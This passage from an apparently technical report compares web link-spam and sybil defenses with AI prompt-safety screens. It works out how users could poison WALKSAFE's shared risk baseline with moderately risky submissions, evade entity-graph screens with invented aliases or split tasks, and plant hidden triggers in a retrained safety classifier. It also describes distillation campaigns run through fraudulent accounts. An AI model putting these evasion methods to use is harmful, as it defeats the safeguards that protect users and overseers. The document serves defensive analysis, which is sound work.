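Larger alliances create more conflict between members. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina calculate the scores for ten farms with between 1,000 and 10,000 boosting pages. The largest farm would do better alone than in an alliance whose targets link in a ring, but if every target links to every other, all ten farms gain, and the smallest gains most. A newcomer has to bring roughly the average number of pages to be worth admitting. In a ring of two farms with 20 and 10 boosting pages, the owner of the larger farm should require a newcomer to bring at least 16.

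The owners can also choose how to divide the combined score among their targets. Four targets can link to one another in 1,606 ways that keep that score at its maximum. With 100 boosting pages per farm, one target's score can range from about 32/N to 165/N, depending on the arrangement.

### Links from honest pages

Farm owners also place links on pages that belong to other people, such as message boards and web directories. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina call these hijacked links, and the score they bring to the farm is its leakage, λ. Adding it to the target's equation gives

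p = [cλ + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N]/(1 − c²)

Leakage of 1/N, roughly the entire score of an average page, is worth as much as 6.7 boosting pages at c = 0.85.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina assumed that the leakage was a fixed amount, and concluded that every hijacked link should point to the target. Du, Shi and Zhao (2007), in *Using Spam Farm to Boost PageRank*, found that this assumption was wrong. The leakage depends on which links the owner adds, because a hijacked page divides its score among all its links. In their six-page example web, a hijacked page already linked to the target, and adding a second link from it to a boosting page raised the target's score from 0.4223 to 0.4245. Under their assumptions about ordinary message boards and blogs, the best farm has every hijacked page link to the target and to all the boosting pages.

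The gain is tiny in the six-page web but can be much larger in other cases. Suppose a blog post has nine honest links and a spammer adds one to the target. The target receives 0.85 × 1/10, or 8.5%, of the post's score. If the spammer also adds links to nine boosting pages, 10 of the post's 19 links go to the farm, and the target receives about 39% once the boosting pages have passed on their shares. A site that lets strangers post links should therefore limit how many each stranger can add.

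### TrustRank

The simplest way to remove the farm's supply of score is to stop jumping to its pages. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, did this with seeded PageRank, using sites that a person had inspected and approved as the seeds. TrustRank assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones, which they call "approximate isolation". Spam pages often link to good ones, but they gain no trust by doing so, because trust travels forward along links.

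Trust should weaken with distance from a seed, since a site five links away is less certain to be good than one the seed links to directly. It should also weaken when a page links to hundreds of others, because its owner has probably checked each one less carefully. PageRank's formula already does both.

Gyöngyi and colleagues looked for useful seeds by reversing every link in the graph and running PageRank on the result. This "inverse PageRank" favors sites from which a walker can reach many others. They applied it to the 31 million sites in the August 2003 index of the search engine AltaVista and took the top 25,000. Many of these were spam, because spammers had copied an entire web directory with all its outgoing links. The researchers dropped every site that wasn't in a major web directory, which left about 7,900, and inspected the top 1,250. They kept 178 as seeds, each run by an identifiable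 organization such as a university, government body or company.

For the test, they sorted the sites by PageRank into 20 buckets, each with 5% of the total score. The top bucket held 86 sites and the bottom one 5 million. They drew 50 sites at random from each bucket. Of these 1,000 sites, they judged 748 to be usable, and 135 of those were spam. Gyöngyi made these judgments himself after watching search-company experts at work, and they acknowledge that this could have introduced bias.

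TrustRank's top five buckets contained virtually no spam. In PageRank buckets of the same sizes, almost 20% of the usable sites in the second bucket were spam, as were about half of those in the ninth and tenth. Spam sites from PageRank's second bucket fell by seven buckets on average under TrustRank.

TrustRank was much less useful farther down the ranking. Of the sample sites in its top ten buckets, 86% were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and those buckets left out 45% of the good sites. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links and so received no trust, whatever their quality. This is tolerable for web search, because those sites rank near the bottom anyway. But a screen that treated a lack of trust as a sign of danger would flag harmless prompts because they were new or obscure.

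### What an attacker can still gain

If none of the seeds is in the farm, the jump term disappears from both of the farm's equations. They become b = cp/k and p = cλ + ckb, and so

p = cλ/(1 − c²)

The target's score no longer depends on the number of boosting pages, so a million of them are no better than one. Without leakage, the score is zero.

With leakage, the farm still helps. At c = 0.85, the target scores 3.06λ, compared with 0.85λ with the same hijacked links but no farm. The loop between the target and its boosting pages still multiplies the score by 3.6, but the target now scores zero without trust from outside. Alliances also still raise scores. If two targets each receive λ and link only to each other, each scores cλ/(1 − c), or 5.67λ, which is 1.85 times the 3.06λ it would get from its own farm alone.

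Seeding therefore makes bare pages worthless to a spammer but links from trusted sites more valuable, so spammers still have a reason to fill a trusted site's comment section with links. A lower damping factor would weaken the loop, whose multiplier is only 1.33 at c = 0.5, but would also leave less trust for honest sites several links from a seed.

### Detecting manufactured support

A search engine can also run PageRank with and without seeding and compare the results. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina define a page's relative spam mass as the share of its ordinary score that disappears when the walker jumps only to known good pages. The target of an isolated farm has a spam mass of 1. Suppose instead that a farm with 100 boosting pages has leakage of 10/N in both calculations. The target's ordinary score is 77.1/N and its seeded score is 30.6/N, so its spam mass is 0.60. To lower it to 0.2, the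 owner would need about six times as much leakage, or far fewer boosting pages.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report that the method picked out 25,000 of AltaVista's 31 million sites, and that roughly 95% of these were targets of very large farms. They don't say how many farms it missed. A group of honest sites that the seeds don't reach would also have a high spam mass, so the result depends on how well the seeds cover the honest web.

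Truncated PageRank is instead based on how many links away a page's support is. PageRank can be written as a sum over all the paths that lead to a page, where a path of t links has weight (1 − c)c^t. Truncated PageRank sets the weight to zero for paths of T links or fewer and scales up the other weights to compensate. A page whose support comes mainly from its immediate neighbors should lose much of its score.

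Becchetti, Castillo and colleagues tested this in *Link-Based Characterization and Detection of Web Spam* (in Davison, Najork and Converse, eds., *SIGIR 2006 Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web*, 2006). They used 18.5 million British pages and labeled 5,344 hosts (roughly, websites) by hand, about 16% of them as spam. They trained classifiers on various measures of each host's links. The ranges below come from a simpler and a more complex version of each classifier.

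| Measures available to the classifier | Spam hosts caught | Other hosts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Link counts and related measures | 72.6–74.4% | 2.0–3.1% |
| The above and PageRank | 74.4–77.3% | 1.7–2.6% |
| The above and TrustRank | 77.0–77.3% | 1.8–3.0% |
| Link counts, PageRank and Truncated PageRank | 76.9–78.0% | 1.6–2.5% |
| Link counts, PageRank and number of supporting pages | 77.9–78.9% | 1.4–2.5% |
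| Link counts, PageRank and number of supporting hosts | 76.5–77.4% | 1.3–2.4% |
| All 163 measures | 80.4–81.4% | 1.1–2.8% |

Many spam hosts lost much of their score under Truncated PageRank. But adding Truncated PageRank to the classifier helped only slightly, because link counts and ordinary PageRank already identified most of the same hosts.

Dropping paths of up to four links would not lower the score of the best link farm's target, at least by calculation. If one walker starts on each of the farm's 101 pages, 100 of them are on the target after one click, one is there after two, 100 are there again after three, and the pattern repeats forever. The longer paths therefore repeat whatever the dropped paths contributed. Once the remaining weights are scaled up, the target scores 54.5/N, more than the 46.5/N it gets from ordinary PageRank. The spam hosts that lost score in the experiment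 presumably belonged to farms without such a tight loop.

TrustRank looked better when Becchetti and colleagues examined it alone. Of the measures whose distributions they plotted, it separated spam home pages from normal ones most clearly. But they took their seeds from a public web directory, and 2,626 of the 4,333 hosts they had labeled normal were also seeds. Those hosts received trust as seeds, so the comparison overstates how well TrustRank would separate spam from normal sites that weren't seeds. The directory also listed 21 hosts they had labeled spam, but leaving these among the seeds made no noticeable difference.

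Another approach is to count a page's supporters, the pages from which a visitor can reach it within a few clicks. Becchetti and colleagues counted both supporting pages and supporting hosts, with a thousand pages on one host counting as one host. Five of their ten most informative measures were based on hosts. But as the table shows, a classifier with host counts caught slightly fewer spam hosts than one with page counts, though it also raised slightly fewer false alarms. Counting hosts makes a farm more expensive, but an owner can still buy more domain names.

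A search engine can also limit how much each supporting page contributes to another page's score. In *Robust PageRank and Locally Computable Spam Detection Features*, Andersen, Borgs and colleagues look for spam by examining the pages that contribute most to a page's score. A related patent, *Locally computable spam detection features and robust pagerank*, describes a ranking system that restricts the contribution of a supporting page. In the best link farm, each boosting page adds c/(1 + c) times 1/N, or 0.46/N, to the target's score. A limit of 0.1/N per page would force the owner to run about 4.6 times as many pages for the same result. The attack would still work, because the target's score still rises with the number of boosting pages, k.

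### One prompt or everyone's prompts

A link farm works on the web because its pages share a ranking with everyone else's. Each new page receives part of a fixed supply of random jumps, and the target rises above pages that other people own. A graph that a screen builds from a single prompt and then discards has no honest nodes to outrank and no outside support to capture. An attacker can still dilute the risk in their own prompt, but submitting a thousand other prompts doesn't help. The attacker also can't change KG-DF's fixed library.

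A graph built from many users' prompts is more like the web. WALKSAFE has one, because it stops cleaning up a prompt when the local risk falls below α times the global risk, which is an average over the whole collection. Pan and colleagues used existing training data, so an outsider had no easy way to influence it. But if a company regularly rebuilt the collection from its users' prompts to keep up with new language, users could change the threshold WALKSAFE applies to everyone's prompts. Pan and colleagues didn't test this, and what follows is an inference from their formulas.

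The calculation needs some assumptions, because the paper doesn't specify how to scale the walk frequencies. Suppose that the walk is long, can cross edges in both directions and reaches the whole graph. It then crosses each edge in proportion to 1 − r. To compare graphs of different sizes, count an edge that the walker crosses an average number of times as having a frequency of 1. The average of f × r is then the average risk that the walker meets per step:

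average risk = sum of r(1 − r) ÷ sum of (1 − r)

Now suppose the collection has 10,000 relations, 80% with a risk of 0.1 and 20% with a risk of 0.4. The global risk is 0.143. Let α be 1, and consider a prompt with two relations at 0.4 and two at 0.1. The cleanup removes one of the risky relations, which leaves a local risk of 0.175. That is still too high, so it removes the other one, which lowers the local risk to 0.1. The cleanup then stops, with the two harmless relations intact.

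| Relations added to the collection | Global risk | What remains of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.143 | Both harmless relations |
| 1,700 with a risk of 0.5 | 0.176 | Both harmless relations and one risky one |
| 4,600 with a risk of 0.02 | Just under 0.1 | Nothing |

An attacker who wants dangerous material to survive the cleanup would raise the global risk, which in this example requires adding only 17% to the collection. An attacker could instead disrupt the service by lowering the global risk. Once it drops below 0.1, even a prompt made up entirely of ordinary relations fails to meet the standard, and the cleanup deletes everything. Lowering the risk takes more added relations in this example, but they can all be harmless.

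Moderately risky submissions can be more effective than blatant ones. To raise the global risk to 0.175 with relations at 0.95, an attacker would need about 7,000 of them, because the walker rarely crosses such risky edges. At 0.59, the most efficient level in this example, about 1,600 are enough. A filter that rejected only extreme prompts would miss this most efficient version of the attack. With Perspective as the scorer, the attacker could submit many moderately rude remarks.

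Some details of WALKSAFE would slow an attacker. Its global graph is a set of distinct relations, so sending the same sentence a thousand times adds only one edge. The attacker has to vary the statements, which is easy with invented names. The statements would also have no effect until the company prepared new training examples. But a model trained on the corrupted examples could keep the resulting behavior after the company cleaned up the collection.

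The direction of the attack depends on how the frequencies are scaled. If they are shares that add up to 1, as in the earlier hub example, the average also shrinks as the number of edges grows. Doubling the collection with the same mix of relations would then halve the global risk, so a flood of ordinary prompts would make the cleanup stricter, even if nobody intended it.

The nearest published test involves a classifier without a graph. *Rapid Poison* (2026) examines a defense that generates paraphrases of each new attack and retrains the classifier on them. In its experiments, an attacker could corrupt this process with a small amount of planted material. Some attacks made the classifier worse on harmless requests, such as those that concern a certain subject or mention a certain company. Another created a hidden trigger that let unsafe requests through. These results support the general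 concern that users can corrupt a screen that learns from their prompts, making it too strict or too lenient. They don't show that the calculation for WALKSAFE would hold in practice.

### Protecting a shared baseline

The most direct defense is to start from material that somebody has checked, as TrustRank does. A company could calculate the global risk from a vetted collection of prompts and exclude live traffic, so that no number of submissions would change it. But the collection gets out of date, so someone has to keep reviewing new material. Selecting the material automatically is risky. When Gyöngyi and colleagues searched for well-connected sites, they found many copied directories. A program that looked for well-connected prompts could favor a flood of submissions in the same way.

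Trusting individual entities would work less well than trusting whole prompts. TrustRank assumes approximate isolation, meaning that good pages rarely link to bad ones. On the web, a spammer can get a link from a good page only if its owner is careless. In a shared entity-relation graph, anyone can attach a new relation to "hydrogen" by mentioning hydrogen. If the random walk can cross edges in both directions, every such mention works like a link from a good page to a link farm, and approximate isolation fails.

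A company that wants to learn from traffic could borrow the idea of spam mass by calculating the global risk twice, once from the vetted prompts and once from all prompts. In the example, the flood of moderately risky relations raises the second figure from 0.143 to 0.176, so 19% of it comes from the unvetted prompts. A big news story could cause a similar gap, so a person would have to find out whether the cause was news or an attack. Truncated PageRank is harder to adapt because a prompt's graph has only a few steps between any two entities, and ignoring the short paths would discard most of the evidence.

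Limiting each contributor also helps. If every account can add at most ten relations to the collection, the attacker in the example needs 170 accounts to add 1,700. If a relation also has to come from five different accounts before it counts, the attacker needs 850. These limits help only to the extent that false accounts are hard to open. The five-account rule also excludes a lot of honest material, because people often write about their own relatives, colleagues and problems, and nobody else will submit the same relation.

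## Fake accounts and fresh names

The per-account limits at the end of the previous section depend on stopping one person from opening many accounts. Douceur (2002) concluded in *The Sybil Attack* that, in practice, a network can't do this without an authority that checks people's identities. The network could ask every user to solve a puzzle at the same moment, but an attacker with a hundred times the computing power of the slowest honest user could then answer for a hundred identities. If the network tests users one at a time, a single computer can pass repeatedly under different names.

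Other researchers took it for granted that attackers would have many identities, and looked for scores that extra identities wouldn't raise.

### Scoring from a trusted node

*Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proved that no useful score can resist fake accounts if the scoring rule depends only on the shape of the graph and ignores which node is which. Suppose Alice has the highest score in a network and the attacker has a low one. The attacker creates a fake counterpart for every user and has the fakes rate each other exactly as the real users do. The graph now has two identical halves. A rule that depends only on shape must give the fake Alice the same score as the real one, so the attacker now controls an account that scores as high as Alice's.

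*Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018) applies the same copying trick to rankings whose scores add up to 1. Either the original or the copy must receive at least half of the total, and nothing in the graph shows which one is fake. A spammer can therefore capture half of the web's total score without taking over any real pages.

Cheng and Friedman also showed that some rules resist sybils if they measure reputation from a fixed trusted node, which the attacker can copy but not replace. One such rule is maximum flow, which treats each rating as a pipe whose capacity is the strength of the rating. A user's reputation is the largest total amount that could flow through the pipes from the trusted node to that user.

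Suppose two honest users rate the attacker, with strengths of 3 and 1, and the paths leading to those two users can carry that much flow. The attacker's reputation is then 4. If the attacker creates a thousand sybils, any flow to them still has to pass through the same two ratings, so no sybil can have a reputation above 4.

However, the rule doesn't limit how many sybils can reach a reputation of 4, because it calculates each user's flow separately. A website that gave a vote to everyone with a reputation of at least 4 could give the attacker a thousand votes. The attacker can also rise in the ranking by lowering other users' reputations. If another user receives a flow of 2 directly from the trusted node and 3 through the attacker, that user's total of 5 is higher than the attacker's 4. The attacker can cut that total to 2 by withdrawing the rating it gave.

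A stricter rule uses only the best path from the trusted node, where a path is as strong as its weakest rating. Anyone whose best path runs through the attacker then scores no higher than the attacker, so the attacker can't pull down anyone who ranks above it. But the rule ignores all the evidence outside that path.

### Counting only the first visit

Seeded PageRank also starts from trusted nodes, but a page can still raise its score with links that lead the walker back to it. In the link farms of the previous section, this multiplied the target's score by 3.6. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2007), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, proposed ranking nodes by how soon the walker first arrives. This gives the same order as ranking them by the probability that the walker arrives before its next jump. A page's outgoing links affect only where the walker goes after it first arrives,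 so the page can't use them to improve its own score.

The three-page web from the start of the report shows the difference. A links to B and C, B links to C, C links to A, and B is the seed. The owner of A then creates a fake page D, deletes A's other links, and has A and D link only to each other.

| Page | Seeded PageRank before | Seeded PageRank after | Chance of a visit before the next jump, before | The same chance, after |
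|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.327 | 0.391 | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| B | 0.289 | 0.150 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.384 | 0.128 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| D | – | 0.332 | – | 0.614 |

Under seeded PageRank, one fake page moves A from second place to first and cuts C's score by two-thirds. The chance of a first visit stays the same for all three real pages. If pages are scored by that chance, A could still lower the score of a page that the walker reaches only through A. Scoring by first visits also needs seeds as much as PageRank does, because without them the walker would sometimes jump straight to a fake page.

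### Resistance and distortion

Relying on trusted nodes makes a ranking less accurate, because pages near a trusted node score too high. Farach-Colton and colleagues measure both this harm and the resistance to spam that trusted nodes provide. To measure resistance, they set the total price of all untrusted pages at 1, and the search engine divides that price among the pages by guarding some more closely than others. A ranking's spam resistance is the lowest price per unit of score that a spammer can then find. With one trusted node, and a random walker that has the usual 15% chance of jumping back to it at each click, resistance is at least 0.15. This is because a captured page can keep the walker among the spammer's pages only until the next jump, which takes about seven clicks on average, so the spammer gains at most about seven times the page's original score.

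The harm is distortion, the largest factor by which a ranking overstates or understates any page's score compared with a random walk that never jumps. This definition ignores errors among pages with negligible scores. If the walk always jumps back to a single seed page, that page gets at least 15% of the total score. In a network of 1,000 pages that all link to each other, each page would get 0.1% without jumps, so the distortion is at least 150.

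If a ranking gave all its score to trusted pages, spammers could gain nothing from it, but it would be useless for finding any other page. Farach-Colton and colleagues found that every well-known ranking method had low resistance, high distortion or both. They describe this as an intuitive trade-off, but their main theorems show that one method largely avoids it.

That method, Min-PPR, runs seeded PageRank several times, each time from a different trusted page, or seed. It gives each page the lowest of its scores and rescales the results to add up to 1. Each seed has an inflated score only in its own run, so taking the minimum removes the inflation. According to Farach-Colton and colleagues, Google used this version. They prove that Min-PPR has low distortion for most choices of seeds, and that its resistance is at least the jump probability divided by three times the number of seeds.

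These guarantees hold only if the graph is fast mixing, which means that a random walk's position soon depends very little on where it started. The constants in the proofs are also large. For a graph of a million pages on which the walk takes 20 steps to mix, the low-distortion theorem requires a jump probability of about 0.000012 or less, instead of the usual 0.15, and the guaranteed resistance shrinks in proportion. The theorem therefore doesn't cover ordinary settings, though Min-PPR may do much better in practice than its worst-case guarantee. Farach-Colton and colleagues believe that real networks usually mix fast, but researchers who study fake accounts in social networks have found reasons to doubt it.

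### Defenses that rely on few attack edges

Anyone can create a fake profile on a social network, but a friendship with a real person requires that person to accept a request. Many defenses therefore assume that attack edges, the links between honest users and fake accounts (sybils), are scarce, even when the sybils have thousands of links to each other.

SybilGuard, from 2006, starts one random walk at a trusted user and another at the user it is checking, and accepts the user if the two walks meet. Its successor, SybilLimit, runs many short walks from each side and compares the last link of each walk. Suppose a network has 10,000 friendships and each side ends up with 100 of these links, chosen at random. The chance that the two sets share at least one link is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, and further tests can raise it close to 100%. Walks that start among the sybils seldom cross the bridge, so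 they seldom end on a link that the trusted user's walks also found. Some sybils still get through, but only a limited number for each attack edge.

SybilRank sends short walks from several trusted users and ranks each account by its number of visits divided by its number of friends. The walks have to be short because long ones would spread into the region of fake accounts. Dividing by the number of friends stops a fake account from ranking higher just because it has many fake friends.

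SumUp, a defense for online voting, fixes the problem that maximum flow has with large numbers of sybils by sending all votes to a trusted vote collector at the same time. Links near the collector have enough capacity for everyone's vote, but each link farther out carries only one, so a thousand sybils behind three distant attack edges can cast only three votes in total. If a sybil gets into the region near the collector, though, many false votes can get through.

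### How fake accounts behave in practice

Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, found that SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SumUp and a similar system called SybilInfer all worked in roughly the same way, by ranking the close-knit community around the trusted user above everyone else. This works if all honest users belong to one community. But many real networks consist of several groups with few links between them, and in those networks the systems can't tell honest people in other groups from sybils.

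Viswanath and colleagues tested how communities among honest users affect four defenses against fake accounts, or sybils. They built a network of 512 honest users and attached 256 sybils to it with 40 links. They then gradually rewired the honest users into two communities, keeping each user's number of friends the same. By the time only five links joined the communities, all four defenses were close to guessing. Across eight real networks, the correlation between the strength of the communities and the accuracy of the defenses was −0.81. Attackers could also choose whom to befriend. In a Facebook network of 514 graduate students, sybils that befriended people close to the trusted user ranked above honest users.

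It is also doubtful that attack edges are scarce. Alvisi, Clement and colleagues simulated the copying attack in *SoK*, a survey of these defenses, by duplicating a Facebook network of 63,392 people and joining the copy to the original. They checked whether the join was noticeable by measuring conductance, which is low when relatively few edges connect some part of a graph to the rest.

| Attack edges | Attack edges per fake account | Estimated conductance |
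|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | – | 0.020 |
| 8,119 | 0.13 | 0.005 |
| 81,434 | 1.28 | 0.020 |

With about 8,000 attack edges, or links between fake and real accounts, the sparse connection between the two groups is obvious. With ten times as many, conductance is back to normal, although the average fake account is friends with little more than one real account. If strangers accept a fifth of the requests they receive, each fake account needs to send only six or seven to reach that average.

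Reports from two social networks differ on how real sybils connect to honest users. At Tuenti, a Spanish network, SybilRank found large clusters of fake accounts with few links to honest users, as the theory predicts. An undisclosed share of the other accounts was also fake, so outsiders can't tell how many SybilRank missed. At RenRen, a Chinese network, researchers found no such clusters. Most sybils there had many attack edges to honest users and no links to other sybils.

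Alvisi and colleagues simulated a RenRen-style attack on the Facebook network and measured how often each defense ranked a random honest user above a random sybil. SybilLimit did so 45% of the time, SybilGuard 44% and three other methods between 34% and 49%. All five did worse than random ranking, which would score 50%. They included the method Alvisi and colleagues favored, a seeded PageRank that had withstood more attack edges than SybilLimit in their earlier tests.

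Much simpler checks worked at RenRen, where researchers flagged an account if people accepted fewer than half of its friend requests and almost none of its friends knew each other. This caught more than 98% of the sybils and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of honest users. But attackers who know the rule can have their sybils befriend one another. If honest users accept 10% of requests, a sybil that sends them ten gains one friend. It then needs other sybils to accept eight more requests to reach 9 out of 18. (Alvisi and colleagues' general formula gives a minimum of seven, which leaves the sybil just short of half.) Those extra links create the kind of cluster that SybilRank can find, so the two defenses work better together than alone.

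*Thank You For Being A Friend* (Koll, Schwarzmaier and colleagues) tests three defenses that combine graphs with information about behavior. Íntegro predicts which honest users are likely to accept strangers and gives their links less weight. VoteTrust counts rejected friend requests against the sender. SybilFrame first estimates whether each account is fake and whether each link joins two accounts of the same type, then adjusts each estimate based on its neighbors.

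In the simulated attack, a sybil sent friend requests at random until someone accepted, then sent requests to that person's friends. People are more willing to accept a request from someone they share friends with, so the chance of success rose from 20% to as much as 70%. All three defenses performed poorly. VoteTrust did best, but to catch every sybil it would have had to flag about 30% of honest users. When Koll and colleagues lowered the range of acceptance rates to between 10% and 50%, this fell to about 10%, which is still far too many for a network with millions of members. Koll and colleagues didn't have the data behind the original classifiers, so they assigned them the error rates reported by the classifiers' designers. SybilFrame's link classifier missed 80% of attack edges, and the system worked much better in a test where the classifier missed only 30%.

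### The cost of being new

Defenses against sybils often penalize honest newcomers, who also have few connections. SybilLimit repeatedly removes everyone with fewer than five links before it starts. In a network of 92,117 Wikipedia users, Alvisi and colleagues found that this step removed more than 85% of the users.

EigenTrust, the file-sharing system described at the start of the report, reserves 10% of downloads for peers with zero trust. New peers start with no ratings and therefore zero trust, and they could never earn any if nobody downloaded from them. Kamvar and colleagues describe how to abuse this rule in their "threat model E". An attacker creates thousands of identities, sends a bad file whenever somebody picks one of them, and then replaces that identity with a new one, so the attacker's reputation never gets worse.

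Suppose there are 100 honest newcomers and an attacker with 9,900 throwaway identities. The attacker gets 99% of the downloads set aside for newcomers, so 9.9% of all downloads are bad. The 10% rule limits the damage to the rest of the network, but the honest newcomers it is meant to help get only 0.1% of all downloads between them and have almost no chance to build a reputation.

Kamvar and colleagues propose making identities harder to get, for example by having each new user solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that is easy for people and hard for computers. This has turned out to be cheap to get around. Alvisi and colleagues put the price of beating a CAPTCHA at a fraction of a cent, and Koll and colleagues cite underground prices of 2 to 10 cents for a ready-made fake account. At those account prices, an attacker who uses each identity once can deliver 1,000 bad files for $20 to $100. The 850 accounts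 needed to shift WALKSAFE's threshold in the previous section's example would cost $17 to $85.

Stricter signup requirements, such as a higher fee or an identity check, help because an honest user meets them once and keeps the account for years, while an attacker has to meet them again after every ban. But they also keep out people who can't pay or don't want to show a company their passport.

### Fraudulent accounts at AI companies

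The idea of a sybil applies directly to an AI company's customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three distillation campaigns, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to do it with Claude. It attributes the campaigns to three Chinese AI companies and counts about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges: over 150,000 by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. That averages about 690 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach.

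The developers got access through resellers that run large networks of accounts. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts (sybils) at once and camouflaged the distillation requests by mixing them with requests from unrelated customers.

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic later attributed a larger campaign to Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. That is about 850 a day per account, more than the average account in the earlier campaigns made in total.

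Claude's customers don't befriend or rate each other, so Anthropic has no social network to analyze, and defenses based on attack edges can't help much. It has to link accounts using other evidence. Anthropic used internet addresses, technical details of the requests, and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognize as one operation.

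A company can draw this evidence as a graph in which an edge joins two accounts that share a payment card or an address. A sybil in a social network seeks links to honest users because those links make it look trustworthy. In the company's graph, a link can count against an account, so a fraudulent customer tries to avoid any link that could connect it to an account the company has already banned. A shared address is weak evidence by itself. Alvisi and colleagues note that blocking an address penalizes everyone who uses it, which can include a whole university or office.

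Anthropic has also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes that fraudulent customers used most. These checks make each account harder to get, but someone can still buy access through a reseller that has passed them.

In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American models. They say the companies spread their requests over several AI developers, cloud platforms and resellers so that none of them could detect the whole campaign. Some resellers also automatically hide information about the user. The agencies advise AI companies to share information with each other and to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as their plan allows. A lower usage limit for new accounts would work like EigenTrust's 10% share, giving newcomers a chance while restricting what a throwaway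 account can do.

### Tasks in pieces

Someone can also split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts and send them in separate prompts or from separate accounts. G-Guard and CogGSE, the conversation screens described earlier, can connect parts sent in the same conversation, but neither tracks a user across conversations or accounts.

Anthropic's distillation report shows what a company can detect across accounts. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Nobody would block that prompt by itself, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic now has classifiers to detect such patterns and tools to detect coordination among large numbers of accounts.

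Those methods depend on volume and repetition. A harmful task split into ten pieces may involve ten different questions, each asked once, and only the way the answers fit together would reveal it. Checking every pair of accounts for answers that fit together would produce too many false matches. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a test that wrongly matched one pair in a million would produce 500,000 false matches. A company can search much more effectively if it first works out which accounts probably belong to the same person and then examines their requests together. Linking accounts therefore helps against split tasks as well as distillation, but it fails against someone who keeps the accounts well separated and makes few requests from each.

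### New names for old things

In an entity-relation graph, a sybil is a new name for something that already has one. The new name might be slang, a brand name or a code word the user made up. Unless the screen treats both names as the same entity, each gets its own node, and the risk attached to one doesn't affect the other.

The assumption of few attack edges fails here because anyone can link a name to any entity by mentioning both in a prompt, which is also why approximate isolation failed in the previous section. It is as if every request in the social-network experiments were accepted and took no effort to send. An attacker could meet SybilLimit's requirement of five links by making the prompt a little longer.

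The theorems about trusted nodes fit better, but they limit how far an attacker can raise a score, and the author of a dangerous prompt wants a low one. If a screen measures risk by the flow from known dangerous substances, a new name starts with a risk score of zero. The screen could instead measure trust by the flow from known harmless entities and treat anything with too little trust as suspicious. Maximum flow would then limit how much trust a new name could gain, as long as the user's own statements carried none. If "X is a kind of flour" could pass trust from flour to X, the user could write as many such statements as needed. The trust would therefore have to come from a library that users can't edit, such as KG-DF's.

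Merging aliases before scoring is a more direct remedy. The screen looks up each name in a dictionary of synonyms, brand names and slang, and treats the two names in a definition such as "let's call it X" as synonyms. It then combines their nodes and relations. How much this helps depends on how the screen combines the risks. Suppose a substance has one relation at risk 0.9 under its usual name, and the user gives it an alias with four relations at 0.1. After merging, the maximum risk is 0.9, but the average is only 0.26. A screen that averages would let the low-risk relations dilute the dangerous one even though it had merged the names.

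A screen can also wrongly merge different things that share a name. "Mercury" is a metal, a planet and a Roman god, and a screen that combined them would treat some astronomy questions as questions about poison. Dictionaries also lag behind slang, so some names in prompts will always be missing from them.

A fake account works best if nobody at the company ever finds out who is behind it, but an alias is usually worthless unless the main model can interpret it. The information the screen needs is therefore normally in the conversation or in the main model itself. Aliases succeed when the main model is better than the screen at interpreting them, so a screen could use a model of similar ability to identify unfamiliar names, or check the answer as well as the prompt. Neither would help if the answer would be the same whatever the name referred to. Disguised wording that stops the screen from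 extracting a name at all is a separate problem.

The screen still needs a default score for names it can't identify. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 prompts contain an unknown name, and five of those 5,000 are dangerous. With a default of zero, all five get through unless the screen detects something else dangerous in the prompt. A default high enough to block them also blocks 4,995 harmless prompts, about 5% of all traffic. Only 0.1% of the prompts with unknown names are dangerous, so a default of 0.001 would be accurate, but it would have the same effect as zero.

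EigenTrust lets a fixed share of strangers through, which doesn't suit this case because one answer about a weapon could do far more damage than one corrupt download. A two-stage system like Anthropic's is more suitable, because it can respond to an unknown name with a second check instead of a refusal. If that check wrongly refused 1% of the harmless prompts it examined, it would turn away about 50 people in the example, or 0.05% of the total. The company would have to pay for 5,000 extra checks, and attackers could raise that bill by filling ordinary prompts with invented names.

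## Harmful relations mixed with harmless ones

An attacker can keep the same name or account and hide harmful relations among harmless ones. This camouflage works against any score that lets good evidence offset bad evidence. Simulations of file-sharing networks show how much attackers can gain this way and what they must give up to do it.

### Colluders and spies

Kamvar and colleagues simulated EigenTrust under four kinds of attack, called threat models A to D. Their standard network had 60 ordinary good peers, 3 pre-trusted peers and 42 malicious ones, and they averaged each result over five runs. To favor the attackers, they started each malicious peer with ten neighbors, chosen from the best-connected peers, and each ordinary good peer with two. Good peers sent a bad file by mistake 5% of the time.

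In model A, malicious peers work alone, always send bad files, and give good ratings to anyone who sends them a bad file. In model B, they know each other in advance and form a ring in which each member gives all its trust to the next. When the ring made up 40% of the network, about 87% of downloads were bad without a reputation system and about 10% with EigenTrust. Honest mistakes probably account for around half of that 10%. The ring fails because it receives hardly any trust from outside, since honest peers have no reason to rate its members well and the random walker keeps jumping back to the pre-trusted peers.

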